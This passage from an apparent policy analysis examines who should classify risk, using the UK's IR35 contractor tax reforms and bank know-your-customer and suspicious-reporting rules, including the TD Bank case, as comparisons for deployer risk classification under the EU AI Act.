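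It is often hard to tell employees from contractors. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, explains in *Investigation into the implementation of IR35 tax reforms* (2022) that there is no single statutory definition of employment, so someone has to weigh several factors for each role, including who controls the work, whether the contractor may send a substitute, and how much financial risk the contractor bears. Even the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), can lose an argument about status. Young (2026) reports in *HMRC concedes defeat on referees as decade-long IR35 fight ends* that HMRC spent about a decade trying to establish that a group of football referees were employees, and gave up in June 2026.

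### When contractors classified themselves

From April 2000, the contractor's own company decided whether the rules applied. In 2016, HMRC estimated that only 10% of these companies applied the rules correctly and that the lost tax for 2016–17 was £440 million. Several attempts to improve compliance between 2007 and 2015 had failed.

The threshold model helps explain why. According to HMRC's *Update to the impacts of the 2021 off-payroll working rules reform* (2025), the later reform raised the tax on an average affected worker by £10,000 a year, including employer taxes. Suppose a contractor could save that much by wrongly rating her work as outside the rules, and would owe the £10,000 plus a 30% penalty if HMRC caught her. An honest rating would be cheaper only if her chance of being caught was above 77%. HMRC could not come close to that rate because it had to examine each company separately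 for each engagement.

The government moved the tax classification decision from contractors to public-sector clients in April 2017, which affected about 50,000 personal service companies. In April 2021 it did the same for medium-sized and large clients in the private and voluntary sectors, affecting an estimated 180,000 more. Contractors who work for small private clients still classify themselves.

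A client gains less than a contractor does from a wrong outside rating. Suppose £4,000 of the £10,000 is employer contributions and the other £6,000 is tax the contractor would have paid. The client saves only the £4,000 but owes the full £13,000 if HMRC finds the mistake, so the correct rating is cheaper for the client once the chance of detection is above 31%. HMRC can also check hundreds of ratings by investigating one large client.

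This advantage disappears if contractors refuse to work inside IR35 unless the client pays them an extra £6,000, because the client then saves the full £10,000 by rating them outside. The evidence suggests most contractors could not insist on this. HMRC's *Short-term impact of the Off-Payroll Working Rules Reform* (2022), a telephone survey of 353 private and voluntary organisations by IFF Research, found that most had not changed the fees they paid, although increases were more common than cuts.

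### A statement that carries liability with it

Under the current rules, the client must record its decision in a status determination statement. According to *ESM10013*, a page of the internal manual of HMRC, the tax authority, the statement is valid only if the client says whether the contractor would be an employee if it engaged her directly, gives its reasons, and has taken reasonable care in reaching its conclusion. Advertising a job as "outside IR35" is not enough.

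The client gives the statement to the contractor and, if it hired her through an agency, to the agency. If there are several agencies, each passes the statement to the next until it reaches the one that pays her company. If the rules apply, that agency normally becomes the "deemed employer" and must deduct the tax and pay it to HMRC. A firm that receives the statement and fails to pass it on is liable for the tax, so every firm in the chain has a financial reason to pass it on before the next payment.

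The manual page *ESM10012* gives the example of a clothing company that hires a worker through an agency. The company takes reasonable care but wrongly concludes that the worker is outside the rules. If it tells neither the worker nor the agency, it owes the unpaid tax when HMRC discovers the error. If it sends both of them a statement of its conclusion and reasons, the agency owes the tax, even though the clothing company made the decision.

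This protects careful clients and gives agencies a reason to check their ratings. But agencies also earn money by placing contractors, and one client in the survey complained that they argue against an inside rating "because they want the sale". An agency gets its share of the fee immediately and may never be billed for the tax on a wrong outside rating.

The protection also does little for a client that hires a contractor directly. That client is the deemed employer and owes any unpaid tax however careful it was, though care can still help it avoid a penalty. In the survey, clients hired about three-quarters of their personal service companies directly.

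HMRC's *ESM10014* defines reasonable care as what a prudent and reasonable person would do in the client's position. HMRC expects more of a multinational than of a much smaller firm. A client should keep records, involve someone who understands the work and reconsider its decision if the work changes. It can pay an adviser to make the decision but remains responsible for checking it. It may give one rating to a group of contractors with the same terms and working practices. A blanket determination, which rates a varied group without considering individual cases, does not count as reasonable care, even if every rating is "inside".

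The penalty for a blanket inside rating seems weak, however. If the client has not taken reasonable care, liability for any tax due returns to it. But a contractor who was independent owed no employment tax, and HMRC's remedy is to refund the deductions. If the contractor should have been rated inside, the agency has usually deducted the tax already and can have its payments corrected when the client becomes liable. The rule requires reasonable care in both cases, but a client that wrongly rates everyone outside can face years of unpaid tax.

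### How much did the reforms raise?

HMRC estimated that public bodies put at least 50,000 more people on their payrolls in the first two years after the 2017 reform. It first calculated that this raised an extra £550 million in the first year, then reduced the figure to £250 million after subtracting the tax that the workers and their companies would otherwise have paid. It had expected £150 million. *Lessons from implementing IR35 reforms* (2022), a report by the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, gives HMRC's estimate for the second year as £275 million.

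To assess the 2021 reform, HMRC used tax records to count people who had moved from their own company's payroll to another organisation's. It found about 280,000 between October 2019 and March 2022. It attributed around 40% of the moves, or about 120,000 workers, to the reform by comparing the total with earlier trends. It also estimated that 45,000 fewer people than expected had started working through their own companies. HMRC concluded that the reform had raised about £4.2 billion by the end of March 2023.

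These figures are uncertain because the pandemic disrupted the labour market in the same years, and HMRC says it could not completely separate the reform's effects from the pandemic's. HMRC also had to guess which companies to count, because the law does not define a personal service company. The estimate of 45,000 is especially likely to include other changes in the labour market. But the combined evidence makes it unlikely that the reform had no effect, especially since HMRC found little sign of further change once the transition was over.

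More revenue does not prove that clients classified accurately. If a client wrongly classifies an independent contractor as inside the rules, the tax she pays counts towards the £4.2 billion, at least until she gets it back. Most of the 280,000 also no longer needed classifying, because about 96% became employees of another organisation. Only 4% kept their companies and paid tax as deemed employees. Some clients may have assessed a contractor as inside and then offered her a job, while others may have stopped using contractors' companies to avoid assessing anyone.

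HMRC probably underestimated the cost to clients. It expected the private-sector reform to cost them £8.4 million a year, or £35 for each of 240,000 personal service companies. It assumed that clients would do only the minimum work needed to comply and wouldn't use outside advisers. In the later survey, about half of clients reported ongoing costs of £1 to £999 a month, and about a third reported none. More than a quarter had spent over £5,000 to set up their systems. HMRC also counted savings for contractors who no longer had to classify themselves. The Public Accounts Committee pointed out that HMRC was assuming these contractors had been following the rules, even though HMRC itself estimated that 90% had not.

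### Mistakes by government bodies

In their 2020–21 accounts, government departments reported that they had paid, owed or expected to owe £263 million for applying the rules wrongly. The Department for Work and Pensions recorded a loss of £87.9 million and the Ministry of Justice group £72.0 million. Departments could be expected to classify more accurately than most other clients, because they are large, employ tax specialists and have less to gain from avoiding tax that goes back to the government.

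Many of the errors came from questions about substitutes. One question in HMRC's online tool, Check Employment Status for Tax, was whether the client would ever reject a substitute with the right skills and security clearance. A hiring manager who had never needed to reject anyone might answer no. If the contractor also had to pay the substitute, the tool classified the contractor as self-employed. But the department's contract often gave it the right to reject a substitute, so the answer was wrong, and that one mistake was enough to change the result. Other managers overestimated the contractor's financial risk.

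The managers knew how the contractor worked but not what the contract said, like the engineers who understood their AI systems but misread the legal terms. HMRC told the Public Accounts Committee that smaller organisations might do better because the people responsible for compliance are closer to the hiring. It had little evidence for this, since its checks had mostly covered central government. For the same reason, the £263 million does not measure how common errors were across the public sector.

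HMRC was partly to blame. It published its guidance only two months before the 2017 reform took effect, and the full version of the tool one month before. The tool also left 15% of cases undecided between March 2017 and October 2019, by HMRC's estimate, and 20% after an update. These results aren't errors, and leaving doubtful cases undecided may be safer than always giving an answer, but a client following the official method still has to find another way to classify one contractor in five. HMRC promises to stand by the tool's result only if the client's answers were accurate and followed HMRC's guidance.

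Large errors kept appearing after these early problems. Ingham (2026), in *Cabinet Office sets aside £38.5m for IR35 bill after HMRC ruling*, reports that HMRC began checking the Cabinet Office's decisions in 2019. According to IR35 Shield, a compliance firm that reviewed the accounts, the department stated every year from 2020–21 to 2024–25 that it had applied the rules "with care". In October 2025 HMRC concluded that the department had not taken reasonable care. The department may also owe a penalty of up to £8.9 million.

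The Foreign Office rated 241 contractor engagements inside IR35 and 211 outside in 2024–25. A year later it rated 438 inside and 62 outside (Ingham, 2026, *Foreign Office puts 438 of 500 contractor roles inside IR35 after review*). If the second year's ratings were correct and the true share of outside roles had not changed, about 155 of the first year's outside ratings were wrong. The roles may have changed, or the department may now be overcautious, but it has admitted that a review moved a "high number" of earlier decisions from outside to inside. Ministers have not explained how the errors happened, so the public cannot tell how many came from misunderstanding and how many from a wish to keep contractors.

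The Home Office apparently failed at an earlier stage. It has set aside £80.7 million for contracts it had treated as outsourced services, according to an analysis by the compliance firm CoComply reported in The Global Recruiter's *Home Office Sets Aside £80.7m For IR35 failings* (2026). When a client buys a fully outsourced service, the service company must assess the workers. The Home Office later found that it had been buying labour instead, so it may have been responsible for assessing the workers itself. Describing the contracts as outsourced services had obscured the need to classify, and a vague product description can do the same under the AI Act.

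The total cost of the errors is still growing. The Global Recruiter's *NHS England Face IR35 Liability "in the Tens of Millions"* (2026) reports that NHS England's risk register lists past non-compliance for up to 4,500 people. Many of these stories come from compliance firms, which profit from clients' fear of mistakes, but the sums come from public bodies' own records.

### Did clients rate too many contractors inside?

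The bills show that some clients still under-classified. Clients may also have over-classified, since fear of an unexpected tax bill gives them a reason to treat doubtful cases as inside the tax rules. The National Audit Office heard this concern from several groups but found no clear evidence of how often it happened in the public sector.

Clients also have reasons not to be too cautious. In HMRC's survey, about 44% of corporate groups and 42% of separately run establishments found it harder to recruit contractors after the reform. A good contractor can go to a competitor that offers an outside rating, so clients have more to lose from an inside rating when the skills they need are scarce.

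Surveys disagree about how many clients made blanket determinations, which give all of a client's contractors the same status. In HMRC's survey, only 4% of groups (3% all outside IR35, 1% all inside) and 9% of establishments (3% all outside, 6% all inside) said they had done so. In *The client's perspective*, by IPSE, the association for self-employed workers, 20% of clients had determined that all their contractors were inside, and another 7% had moved all of them to a payroll without assessing them. YouGov surveyed the 501 clients for IPSE, according to Toovey (2023) in *Serious flaws exposed in HMRC's research into the impact of IR35 reforms*.

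Part of the disagreement may come from the definition of a blanket determination. HMRC's survey counted a determination as blanket only if the client made no formal assessment. IPSE's 20% could include clients that assessed each contractor and found that all of them belonged inside, which is legal. In response to a separate question in HMRC's survey, 22% of groups and 29% of establishments said all their personal service companies were inside. These figures are close to IPSE's 20%, so the definition may explain more of the disagreement than any difference in what clients did.

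Both surveys are open to bias. Clients may hesitate to tell researchers working for the tax authority that they skipped a legal duty, and IPSE represents contractors who want the government to rethink IR35. Nearly half of IPSE's respondents did not know what share of their contractors was inside or outside, which makes their other answers less reliable too. In HMRC's survey, 45% of groups and 34% of establishments had rated every contractor outside, more than had rated every contractor inside. This is some evidence that clients did not generally rush to rate everyone inside, but it does not measure whether individual ratings were accurate.

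Some contractors also lost work because clients refused to hire anyone through a personal service company. The Public Accounts Committee noted that this is legal, because clients do not have to use such companies. Similarly, an employer under the AI Act could give up a useful low-risk tool to avoid working out the tool's status. Neither case would count as a wrong rating, since nobody made a rating, but both do much the same harm as over-classification.

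Public Health Wales' *Tax Assurance for Off-Payroll Appointees* reports that the organisation rated all 212 of its temporary off-payroll workers for 2024–25 as inside IR35 and reassessed none of them. These totals don't show whether it was overcautious or all of its contractors really worked like employees. Finding out would require re-examining the contracts and the work for a random sample of inside ratings.

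### Weak appeals and double taxation

A contractor who disagrees with her classification has to complain to the client that made it. According to the government's guidance, *Deemed employer responsibilities under off-payroll working rules*, the contractor or the deemed employer can object in writing until the client makes the last payment for the work. The client must reply with reasons within 45 days, and the original classification stands until it replies.

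If the client refuses to change the classification, the contractor has no independent body to appeal to. She can file a tax return as if she were self-employed and ask HMRC for a refund, but HMRC told the Public Accounts Committee that it did not monitor how often people did this. The committee recommended a fast, independent way to resolve disputes.

The surveys suggest that many contractors complain and few succeed. Toovey reports that 29% disagreed with their rating, 77% of those challenged it, and 17% of the challenges led to a change. Out of 1,000 contractors, about 223 would have challenged their rating and 38 would have got it changed. The low success rate could mean that clients ignored good arguments, or that contractors made bad ones to save tax. An independent appeal would help distinguish the two.

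An inside rating can seem especially unfair because it makes the contractor pay broadly the same tax as an employee without entitling her to holiday pay or other employment rights from the client. Very few contractors have a reason to object to an outside rating, but more would if an inside rating also brought those rights.

When HMRC corrected a wrong outside rating, it used to demand the full tax from the client without subtracting what the contractor and her company had already paid. If the correct tax on her work was £18,000 and they had paid £8,000, HMRC would still collect £18,000 from the client, making £26,000 in total. The contractor could then reclaim the £8,000, leaving the client to pay all the tax on her income. HMRC did not know how often contractors claimed these refunds and did not actively promote them.

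Parliament has since changed the rule so that HMRC can subtract tax the contractor's side has already paid, as SME Today, a business news site, explains. In the example, the client's bill falls from £18,000 to £10,000. The change is fairer and gives clients less reason to classify doubtful cases as inside the rules just to avoid an inflated bill. The old rule in effect fined clients for under-classification, by an amount that depended on how much tax someone else had paid.

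### What changes in 2026 and 2027

The government has since decided to return some of these decisions to contractors by changing the definition of a small company. A company now counts as small if it meets at least two of three conditions: turnover of up to £15 million, a balance sheet total of up to £7.5 million, and up to 50 employees. The old limits were £10.2 million for turnover and £5.1 million for the balance sheet total, according to *Changes to size thresholds for off payroll working* (2025), an article by ICAEW, the chartered accountants' professional body.

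The new limits apply to financial years that began on or after 6 April 2025, but a client's status for IR35 depends on accounts from an earlier year. HMRC's *ESM10006A* explains that for companies with a 12-month financial year, the change will first affect IR35 in the tax year 2027–28. About 10,000 companies will then stop classifying their contractors, affecting around 20,000 people.

HMRC predicts that 2,000 to 2,500 of those contractors will go back to not complying and that each will pay about £10,000 less tax a year, according to Computer Weekly's *HMRC predicts IR35-related £20m annual tax loss*. The forecast may rely on the same assumptions as the original reform. Researchers could test it by comparing contractors at companies just below the new limits with those at companies just above them, before and after April 2027. They would learn more than HMRC could in 2021, when the pandemic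 and the reform overlapped.

Another change, which took effect on 6 April 2026, affects umbrella companies. These companies employ contractors and supply them to clients through agencies. An umbrella company runs the payroll, so the client doesn't have to make an IR35 determination for the contractor. HMRC found that about 54,000 workers moved from their own companies to umbrella companies between October 2019 and March 2022, and it thinks the IR35 reform was a major reason the use of umbrella companies grew.

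Many umbrella companies did not pay the tax they owed. ICAEW's *Prepare for 2026/27* (2026) cites government estimates that in 2022–23 at least 275,000 of the 700,000 or more umbrella company workers, almost 40%, worked for companies that broke the tax rules. Some clients had therefore avoided a difficult classification by using companies that created a different tax problem.

Under the new rules, the agency that has the contract with the client, or the client itself if there is no agency, is also liable for an umbrella company's unpaid payroll tax, according to the policy paper *PAYE changes for the umbrella company market*. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that HMRC can recover the tax from them even if the umbrella company was at fault. The aim is to make agencies and clients choose umbrella companies more carefully. A careful assessment and the right paperwork do not by themselves transfer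 this liability, whereas they can with a status determination statement.

### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

IR35 seems to support having the deployer classify an AI deployment's risk, because the deployer, like the client, is well placed to see what happens in practice. The retailer knows whether its managers tell the database specialist how to do her work, just as an employer knows whether its recruiters rely on a screening assistant's ranking. But recent court cases suggest that a contractor's status can also depend on her other clients and her business as a whole, which the retailer may know little about. The employer may know equally little about how the screening assistant works.

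The 2017 and 2021 reforms took the decision about tax status away from contractors, who had the most to gain from being wrongly classified as outside IR35, and gave it to clients, who kept only part of the savings and could owe all the tax. Moving AI classification from the software company to the employer would not have the same effect, because the employer also gains from a low risk rating. Unless the law made the employer's liability large enough, it would have little reason to be more honest than the software company.

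The IR35 reforms also reduced the number of organisations that HMRC had to check, because one client may hire hundreds of contractors. Letting employers classify the risk of the applicant-screening assistant would have the opposite effect, because an authority would have to check every employer that buys it instead of the one company that sells it.

Contractors' complaints also make over-classification visible, even though they do not always succeed. The clients interviewed for HMRC's survey said their disputes arose when they had rated a contract inside IR35 and the contractor or agency disagreed. A contractor receives the rating with reasons, knows what it costs her and has a right to reply. Her trade association and the trade press can take up her case. The Global Recruiter's *Contractors say IR35 has cost them £44,000* (2026), for example, reports on people who say their clients wrongly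 put them inside IR35.

Nobody in the AI supply chain has a comparable reason to contest a low risk rating, because every firm in the chain benefits from one and the job applicants are outside it. An AI version of the status determination statement would tell the employer why the software company chose its rating, but the employer would still have no incentive to dispute it.

Contractors and clients also have little reason to contest a wrong outside rating, so IR35 relies on HMRC to find those errors. HMRC receives payroll data from the whole economy, which helped it identify the people who had changed how they worked, and it can collect the missing tax when it finds a mistake. Even so, it took about six years to reach a conclusion about the Cabinet Office. A market surveillance authority has no similar record of which employers use AI to rank applicants, and fining a company six years after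 an error wouldn't give rejected applicants the jobs they might have had.

Britain's experience with IR35 therefore supports taking the decision away from whoever benefits most from a low rating, as long as the new decision-maker knows the facts and is liable for its mistakes. The British client met these conditions reasonably well. An employer using AI may know the facts, but it benefits from a low rating. A foundation model provider cannot watch its customers work as a client can watch a contractor.

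## What happens when banks must rate the risk of their own customers?

A bank seldom sees its customers at work, but it sees the money that moves through their accounts. Know-your-customer rules therefore require it to rate each customer's risk of money laundering (disguising the proceeds of crime as honest income). The bank bases this rating partly on information from people who may want to mislead it.

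The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standard. It adopted its current Recommendations in February 2012 and last amended them in February 2025 (FATF, 2012). Recommendation 10 covers customer due diligence, the checks a bank makes on a customer, and Recommendation 17 covers the use of another firm's checks. Countries implement the Recommendations through their own laws. The European Union's version is Regulation 2024/1624, which applies to banks from 10 July 2027 and takes over from an earlier directive.

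### One customer, from application to report

Suppose a used-car dealership applies for a business account. The bank must verify the dealership's identity and find its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. Anyone with a stake of 25% or more counts. Anna owns half of the dealership and a holding company owns the other half. Ben owns 50% of the holding company, Carla 30% and Dan 20%. The bank multiplies the stakes along the chain, so Ben has 25% of the dealership and is a beneficial owner. Carla, with 15%, and Dan, with 10%, are not, unless they control the dealership in some other way. The bank also compares its findings with an official register of owners and reports most discrepancies within 14 days.

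Next, the bank has to understand what the account is for. Article 25 of the regulation lists what the bank should ask about if necessary, including the expected amounts, where the money comes from and where it will go. The dealership says it will pay in about €40,000 a month, half of it in cash, and spend most of the money on cars at auction.

The bank then decides the customer's risk profile. The regulation lists factors that point to higher or lower risk but does not assign them weights. Being cash-intensive is a higher-risk factor, as is having an ownership structure that looks too complex for the business. Public bodies and companies listed on a stock exchange may be lower-risk. One bank might reasonably rate the dealership as ordinary and another as high-risk.

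The rating determines how thoroughly the bank must check the customer. For a low-risk customer, such as a town council, the bank can apply simplified checks, such as verifying its identity up to 60 days after the relationship begins and asking less about the account's purpose. For a high-risk customer, it must apply enhanced checks, which can include asking for evidence of where the money came from, getting a senior manager's approval and examining more transactions. The bank must update its information on high-risk customers at least once a year and on others at least every five years.

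Suppose the bank gives the dealership an ordinary rating, and for eight months account activity matches the bank's predictions. Deposits then rise to €180,000 a month, nearly all in cash. Payments to the auctions stay the same, and the surplus goes to a company abroad. Article 26 requires the bank to check whether transactions fit what it knows about the customer. These don't, so the bank can raise the rating and ask for sales contracts.

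If the bank suspects crime, it must report the dealership to the national financial intelligence unit. It must normally hold the suspicious payment until it has filed the report, and may then release it if the unit hasn't instructed otherwise within three working days. It must not tell the dealership about the report. If the bank can't complete its checks, it must end the relationship.

A bank's first rating of a customer and a software company's rating of its own product under the AI Act both start from a stated intention. But the bank then receives new evidence every day about whether the customer told the truth, so its first rating matters less than the software company's.

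### Relying on another firm's checks

The dealership might later ask a second bank for a loan. Under Article 48, that bank may rely on the first bank's checks of the company's identity, its owners and the purpose of the relationship, but the second bank remains responsible for meeting those requirements. If the first bank overlooked Ben's 25%, the second bank has also failed to identify an owner.

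The two banks need a written agreement, and the first must supply its supporting documents within five working days of a request. The second bank cannot rely on the first to monitor the customer, because the first cannot see what happens in the customer's account at the second.

The regulation distinguishes reliance from outsourcing, in which a contractor carries out checks under the bank's own procedures. FATF's explanatory note makes the same distinction, and its Caribbean counterpart, CFATF, reproduces the note in *Recommendation 17*. A firm that others rely on must itself be regulated, and it usually has its own independent relationship with the customer. A contractor may lack both. The EU therefore lets a bank outsource the collection of documents, but not decisions about a customer's risk profile or whether to accept the customer. There is a narrow exception to this restriction for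 certain investment funds.

The second bank has a reason to test some of the first bank's files before trusting the rest, because it cannot pass its legal responsibility back to the first bank, although their agreement might entitle it to compensation. A careful client under IR35, by contrast, can pass liability for unpaid tax to an agency. The first bank has less reason to make extra effort for a competitor, but it needs the same information for the customer's account with it.

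### When does refusing a customer pay?

A bank earns money from a risky customer for as long as it keeps the account open. Authorities can punish it for missing a crime, but rarely for turning away an honest company. If a bank reports a customer in good faith, Article 72 protects it from liability even if no crime took place.

The effect of a penalty depends on the bank's other options. Suppose, for illustration, that the dealership brings in €4,000 a year. Ordinary checks cost €500 a year and leave a 1 in 1,000 chance that the bank misses a crime and pays a penalty. Enhanced checks cost €3,000 a year and reduce that chance to 1 in 4,000. The bank's average annual profit then depends on the size of the penalty.

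| Penalty | Profit with ordinary checks | Profit with enhanced checks | Profit if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| €2 million | €1,500 | €500 | €0 |
| €3.6 million | –€100 | €100 | €0 |
| €5 million | –€1,500 | –€250 | €0 |

If the penalty is €2 million, the bank does better with a lax rating, and if it is €5 million, the bank closes the account. The bank keeps the dealership and checks it carefully only if the penalty is between about €3.3 million and €4 million. A legislator would struggle to set penalties within such a narrow range for every kind of customer.

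The bank would keep a larger dealership that brought in €10,000 a year, because even at a penalty of €5 million it would earn €5,750 from the account after enhanced checks. The small dealership could make its account profitable again by offering to pay another €500 a year, but a small charity or money-transfer shop might not have the money. High penalties can therefore shut out small customers who are no riskier than the large ones a bank keeps.

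When banks drop whole classes of customer to avoid the cost of judging them individually, officials call it "de-risking". It resembles the blanket determinations in IR35, except that a rejected customer may lose access to banking altogether. EU legislators consider it enough of a problem that they have ordered the European Banking Authority and AMLA, the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, to write guidelines by July 2027 on the customers it affects most. The regulation also requires banks to keep records, including their reasons, when they refuse a customer or close an account because they could not complete the checks. An inspector could use those records to see whether a bank had rejected every money-transfer firm with the same sentence.

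FATF published guidance on the same problem in June 2025. It encourages simplified checks where risk is low and asks firms to consider the risk of excluding people from finance, according to *FATF'S 2025 Guidance*, a summary by the compliance consultancy FinregE. Neither the guidance nor the EU's rules show how often banks refuse honest customers. That rate is hard to measure because a bank that closes an account stops collecting the evidence that could have shown its suspicion was wrong.

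### How more reports can carry less information

Over-reporting is a less visible error, since the customer keeps the account and never learns of the report. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, built the first formal economic model of money-laundering enforcement to show how over-reporting can do harm. The title refers to the fable of a boy who raised so many false alarms that people ignored his real one.

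In the model, a bank decides whether to pay for monitoring. If it does, it gets an imperfect warning sign about each transaction and decides whether to report it. The authority sees only whether the bank filed a report, not how suspicious the bank was, and chooses how hard to investigate reported and unreported transactions. It fines the bank if it uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, but not if the bank reports an honest customer.

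Suppose 100 of a bank's 1,000 transactions are laundering, and a warning sign is right 90% of the time. It flags 90 of the 100 criminal transactions and 90 of the 900 honest ones. If the bank reports only the 180 flagged transactions, half of its reports are correct. Of the 820 it doesn't report, only 10 (about 1.2%) are laundering.

With reports that good, the authority concentrates on the reported transactions. If it investigates 82% of them and 2% of the others, about 164 in total, it uncovers 74 of the 100 cases of laundering. If the bank reports all 1,000 transactions, the reports don't help the authority choose which ones to investigate. It then spreads the same 164 investigations evenly and uncovers only 16 cases, the same number as with no reports.

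The bank reports everything once the fine is high enough. Say a report costs it €50 in staff time. For a transaction without a warning sign, the expected fine for staying silent is the 1.2% chance of laundering, times the 2% chance that the authority finds out, times the fine. In symbols, the bank files a needless report when

$$\beta_0 \times I_0 \times F > c$$

where *β*₀ is the chance that an unflagged transaction is laundering, *I*₀ the chance that the authority investigates it, *F* the fine and *c* the cost of a report. The company in the earlier threshold model compared the same quantities, with the cost of compliance in place of the cost of a report. Here, the bank starts to report everything when the fine passes €205,000.

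A fine can also be too low. If monitoring costs the bank €9 per transaction, the fine must be at least €10,000 to make monitoring worthwhile. With a fine between €10,000 and €205,000, the bank monitors and reports only what looks suspicious. As fines increase, prosecutions first rise and later fall. Takáts calls this pattern an "Information Laffer curve", after the curve on which very high tax rates bring in less revenue.

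Takáts suggests that an authority could lower its fines or promise banks with a good reporting record a temporary exemption from them. It could also charge a fee for each report, because every report makes the others a little less informative. A fee of €100 would raise the bank's cost of reporting to €150 and the upper limit on useful fines to €615,000. The authority could return the fees to the banking industry as a whole, so that they changed banks' behaviour without making the industry poorer.

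More surprisingly, Takáts argues that fines should fall as money laundering becomes more harmful. Greater harm justifies more investigation, which makes a bank more likely to be caught if it fails to report a transaction. In the example, if the authority investigated twice as many unreported transactions, a fine of €102,500 would be enough to make the bank report everything.

The model depends on the authority receiving only a yes or no from the bank. If a bank could also credibly report how suspicious it was, reporting too much would do less damage because the authority could start with the most suspicious cases. Takáts assumes that banks can't do this because no one can later reconstruct what the bank knew at the time. That assumption is probably too strong, since records of a customer's transactions and stated purpose now make it partly possible to reconstruct what the bank knew.

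### What the reporting figures show

The American figures for 1996 to 2004 are consistent with the theory. Takáts cites estimates that fines and restitution rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. The number of suspicious activity reports filed by banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000, and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Yet federal money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined.

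That series is short and has several possible explanations. After the attacks of September 2001, for example, investigators may have used the reports more for intelligence about terrorism than for bringing money-laundering cases. But officials did see banks behave as Takáts predicts. In 2005 FinCEN, the US Treasury unit that receives the reports, warned that banks increasingly believed they could avoid scrutiny by filing more of them, whether or not the conduct was suspicious. This is known as defensive filing. In 2022, dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues still described useless over-reporting as a crucial problem for any anti-money-laundering system to solve.

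Evidence from Italy suggests otherwise. In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) compared the change in reporting at Italian banks after on-site inspections with the change at other banks, to allow for general trends. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially if the authority followed up with action. If the banks had merely been protecting themselves, the increase should have been confined to low-quality reports, but it was not.

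The two findings are compatible if the Italian banks had been monitoring too little. More pressure leads such banks to file useful reports, but leads banks that already monitor well to file uninformative ones. Inspections also differ from fines for missed crimes because an inspector can look at how a bank reaches its decisions, including the decision not to report, so the bank gains less by filing a report on everyone.

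Prosecutions are an incomplete measure of how useful the reports are. In September 2026 FinCEN published an analysis of 33,904 reports that linked about $12.7 billion in suspicious activity to investment scams run from overseas, according to *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Morrison Foerster. One of those reports might never lead to a trial, but together they can reveal how a scam works. The analysis does not show how many other reports went unused.

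### A bank that chose not to look

Takáts assumes that banks report honestly and leaves the fees they earn from customers out of the model. TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, shows what can happen when a bank puts growth ahead of compliance. In October 2024 it pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme.

According to the IRS statement *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), TD Bank's senior executives imposed what the bank called a "flat cost paradigm", under which budgets could not rise from year to year while profits and risks grew. From 2018 to April 2024, the bank did not monitor 92% of its transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion. It added no new monitoring scenarios between 2014 and late 2022, even as it launched new products.

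Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through the bank's accounts. One made large cash deposits into accounts held in other people's names and gave bank employees gift cards worth more than $57,000 to keep processing them. Another used cash machines in Colombia to withdraw money deposited in the United States, with help from five employees. A jewellery business moved nearly $120 million through shell accounts before the bank reported it.

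TD Bank had enough information to see that some of these customers were dangerous. Its staff called the bank an "easy target", and it told branches to stop filing internal reports on certain suspicious customers. It also let more than $5 billion pass through accounts it had already decided to close. Access to transactions does little to help a bank rate its customers' risk if the bank saves money by not examining those transactions, or if the employee who sees the cash has no influence on the rating.

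The criminal penalty came to nearly $1.9 billion. *Lessons Learned from DOJ's First Money Laundering Plea*, by the law firm White & Case, puts the total at about $3 billion, including penalties from other authorities. FinCEN imposed $1.3 billion of that, its largest penalty ever against a bank, and appointed an independent monitor for four years (Westfair Online carries the announcement). The authorities also capped TD Bank's assets and limited its expansion. The cap may deter other banks more than the fine, because it takes away the growth that TD Bank neglected its checks to achieve.

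But the penalties came only after regulators and the bank's own auditors had raised concerns repeatedly over the previous decade. Spread over ten years, $3 billion comes to $300 million a year, and a bank that thought it had a 50% chance of escaping the penalties would expect to pay only half that. One penalty doesn't always prevent further violations, either. Morrison Foerster reports that FinCEN fined the brokerage UBS Financial Services $125 million in August 2026, after fining it $14.5 million in an earlier case.

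### What regulators changed in 2025 and 2026

American regulators are trying to let banks spend less effort on low-risk customers without neglecting dangerous ones. On 7 April 2026 FinCEN proposed new rules for banks' anti-money-laundering programmes. According to FinCEN's summary (2026), banks could move resources from lower-risk to higher-risk areas. Once a bank had properly set up its programme, regulators could take certain supervisory and enforcement actions only over the most serious failures in carrying it out. They would also have to consult FinCEN first. The Federal Reserve proposed matching rules in July.

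Under Morrison Foerster's (2026) reading of the April proposal, regulators would concentrate on significant or systemic failures. In the crying-wolf model, this lowers the expected fine for an isolated miss, which should reduce defensive reporting. PolicyRisk, a service that summarises regulations, adds that the proposal aims to reduce inappropriate account closures. A bank that fears punishment only for large failures has less reason to drop the small car dealership as a customer.

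The danger is that a bank's programme may look sound in its documents but fail in practice. Parts of TD Bank's programme "appeared adequate on paper". Regulators could certainly have called the bank's later failures serious, but they might have found it harder to act in the early years, before anyone knew how much money criminals had moved. Much will depend on what counts as properly setting up a programme, and on whether a bank that doesn't monitor most of its transactions can claim to have done so.

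In August 2026 FinCEN permanently exempted American companies from reporting their owners to the government. American banks will have fewer official records for checking what a customer says about its ownership. EU banks must compare the customer's statement with an official register.

A further proposal in November would make permanent FinCEN's existing relief, which spares banks from identifying and verifying a company's owners again each time the company opens another account. According to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026), the proposal would also specify what a bank must find out about each owner and confirm that the bank may ask for more. Fewer repeated checks will save money, but if a company changes hands between opening its first and second accounts, the change might go unnoticed for longer.

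American regulators also told banks in September that they may talk to customers about suspicious activity. A bank still may not reveal that it has filed a report, but it can ask why a customer made a payment or explain that it has restricted an account because of possible fraud. An honest car dealer could then produce the sales contracts that explain a sudden rise in cash. Otherwise, the bank might have reported the dealer or closed the account.

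The EU is making banks' customer checks more uniform. In February 2026 AMLA published draft standards for consultation, including the text reproduced as *Preamble Recitals* (2026). They would set common requirements across the member states while still requiring each bank to adjust its checks to the customer's risk. This should make it harder for launderers to find a country where banks ask fewer questions, although the results will also depend on how strictly each supervisor applies the standards.

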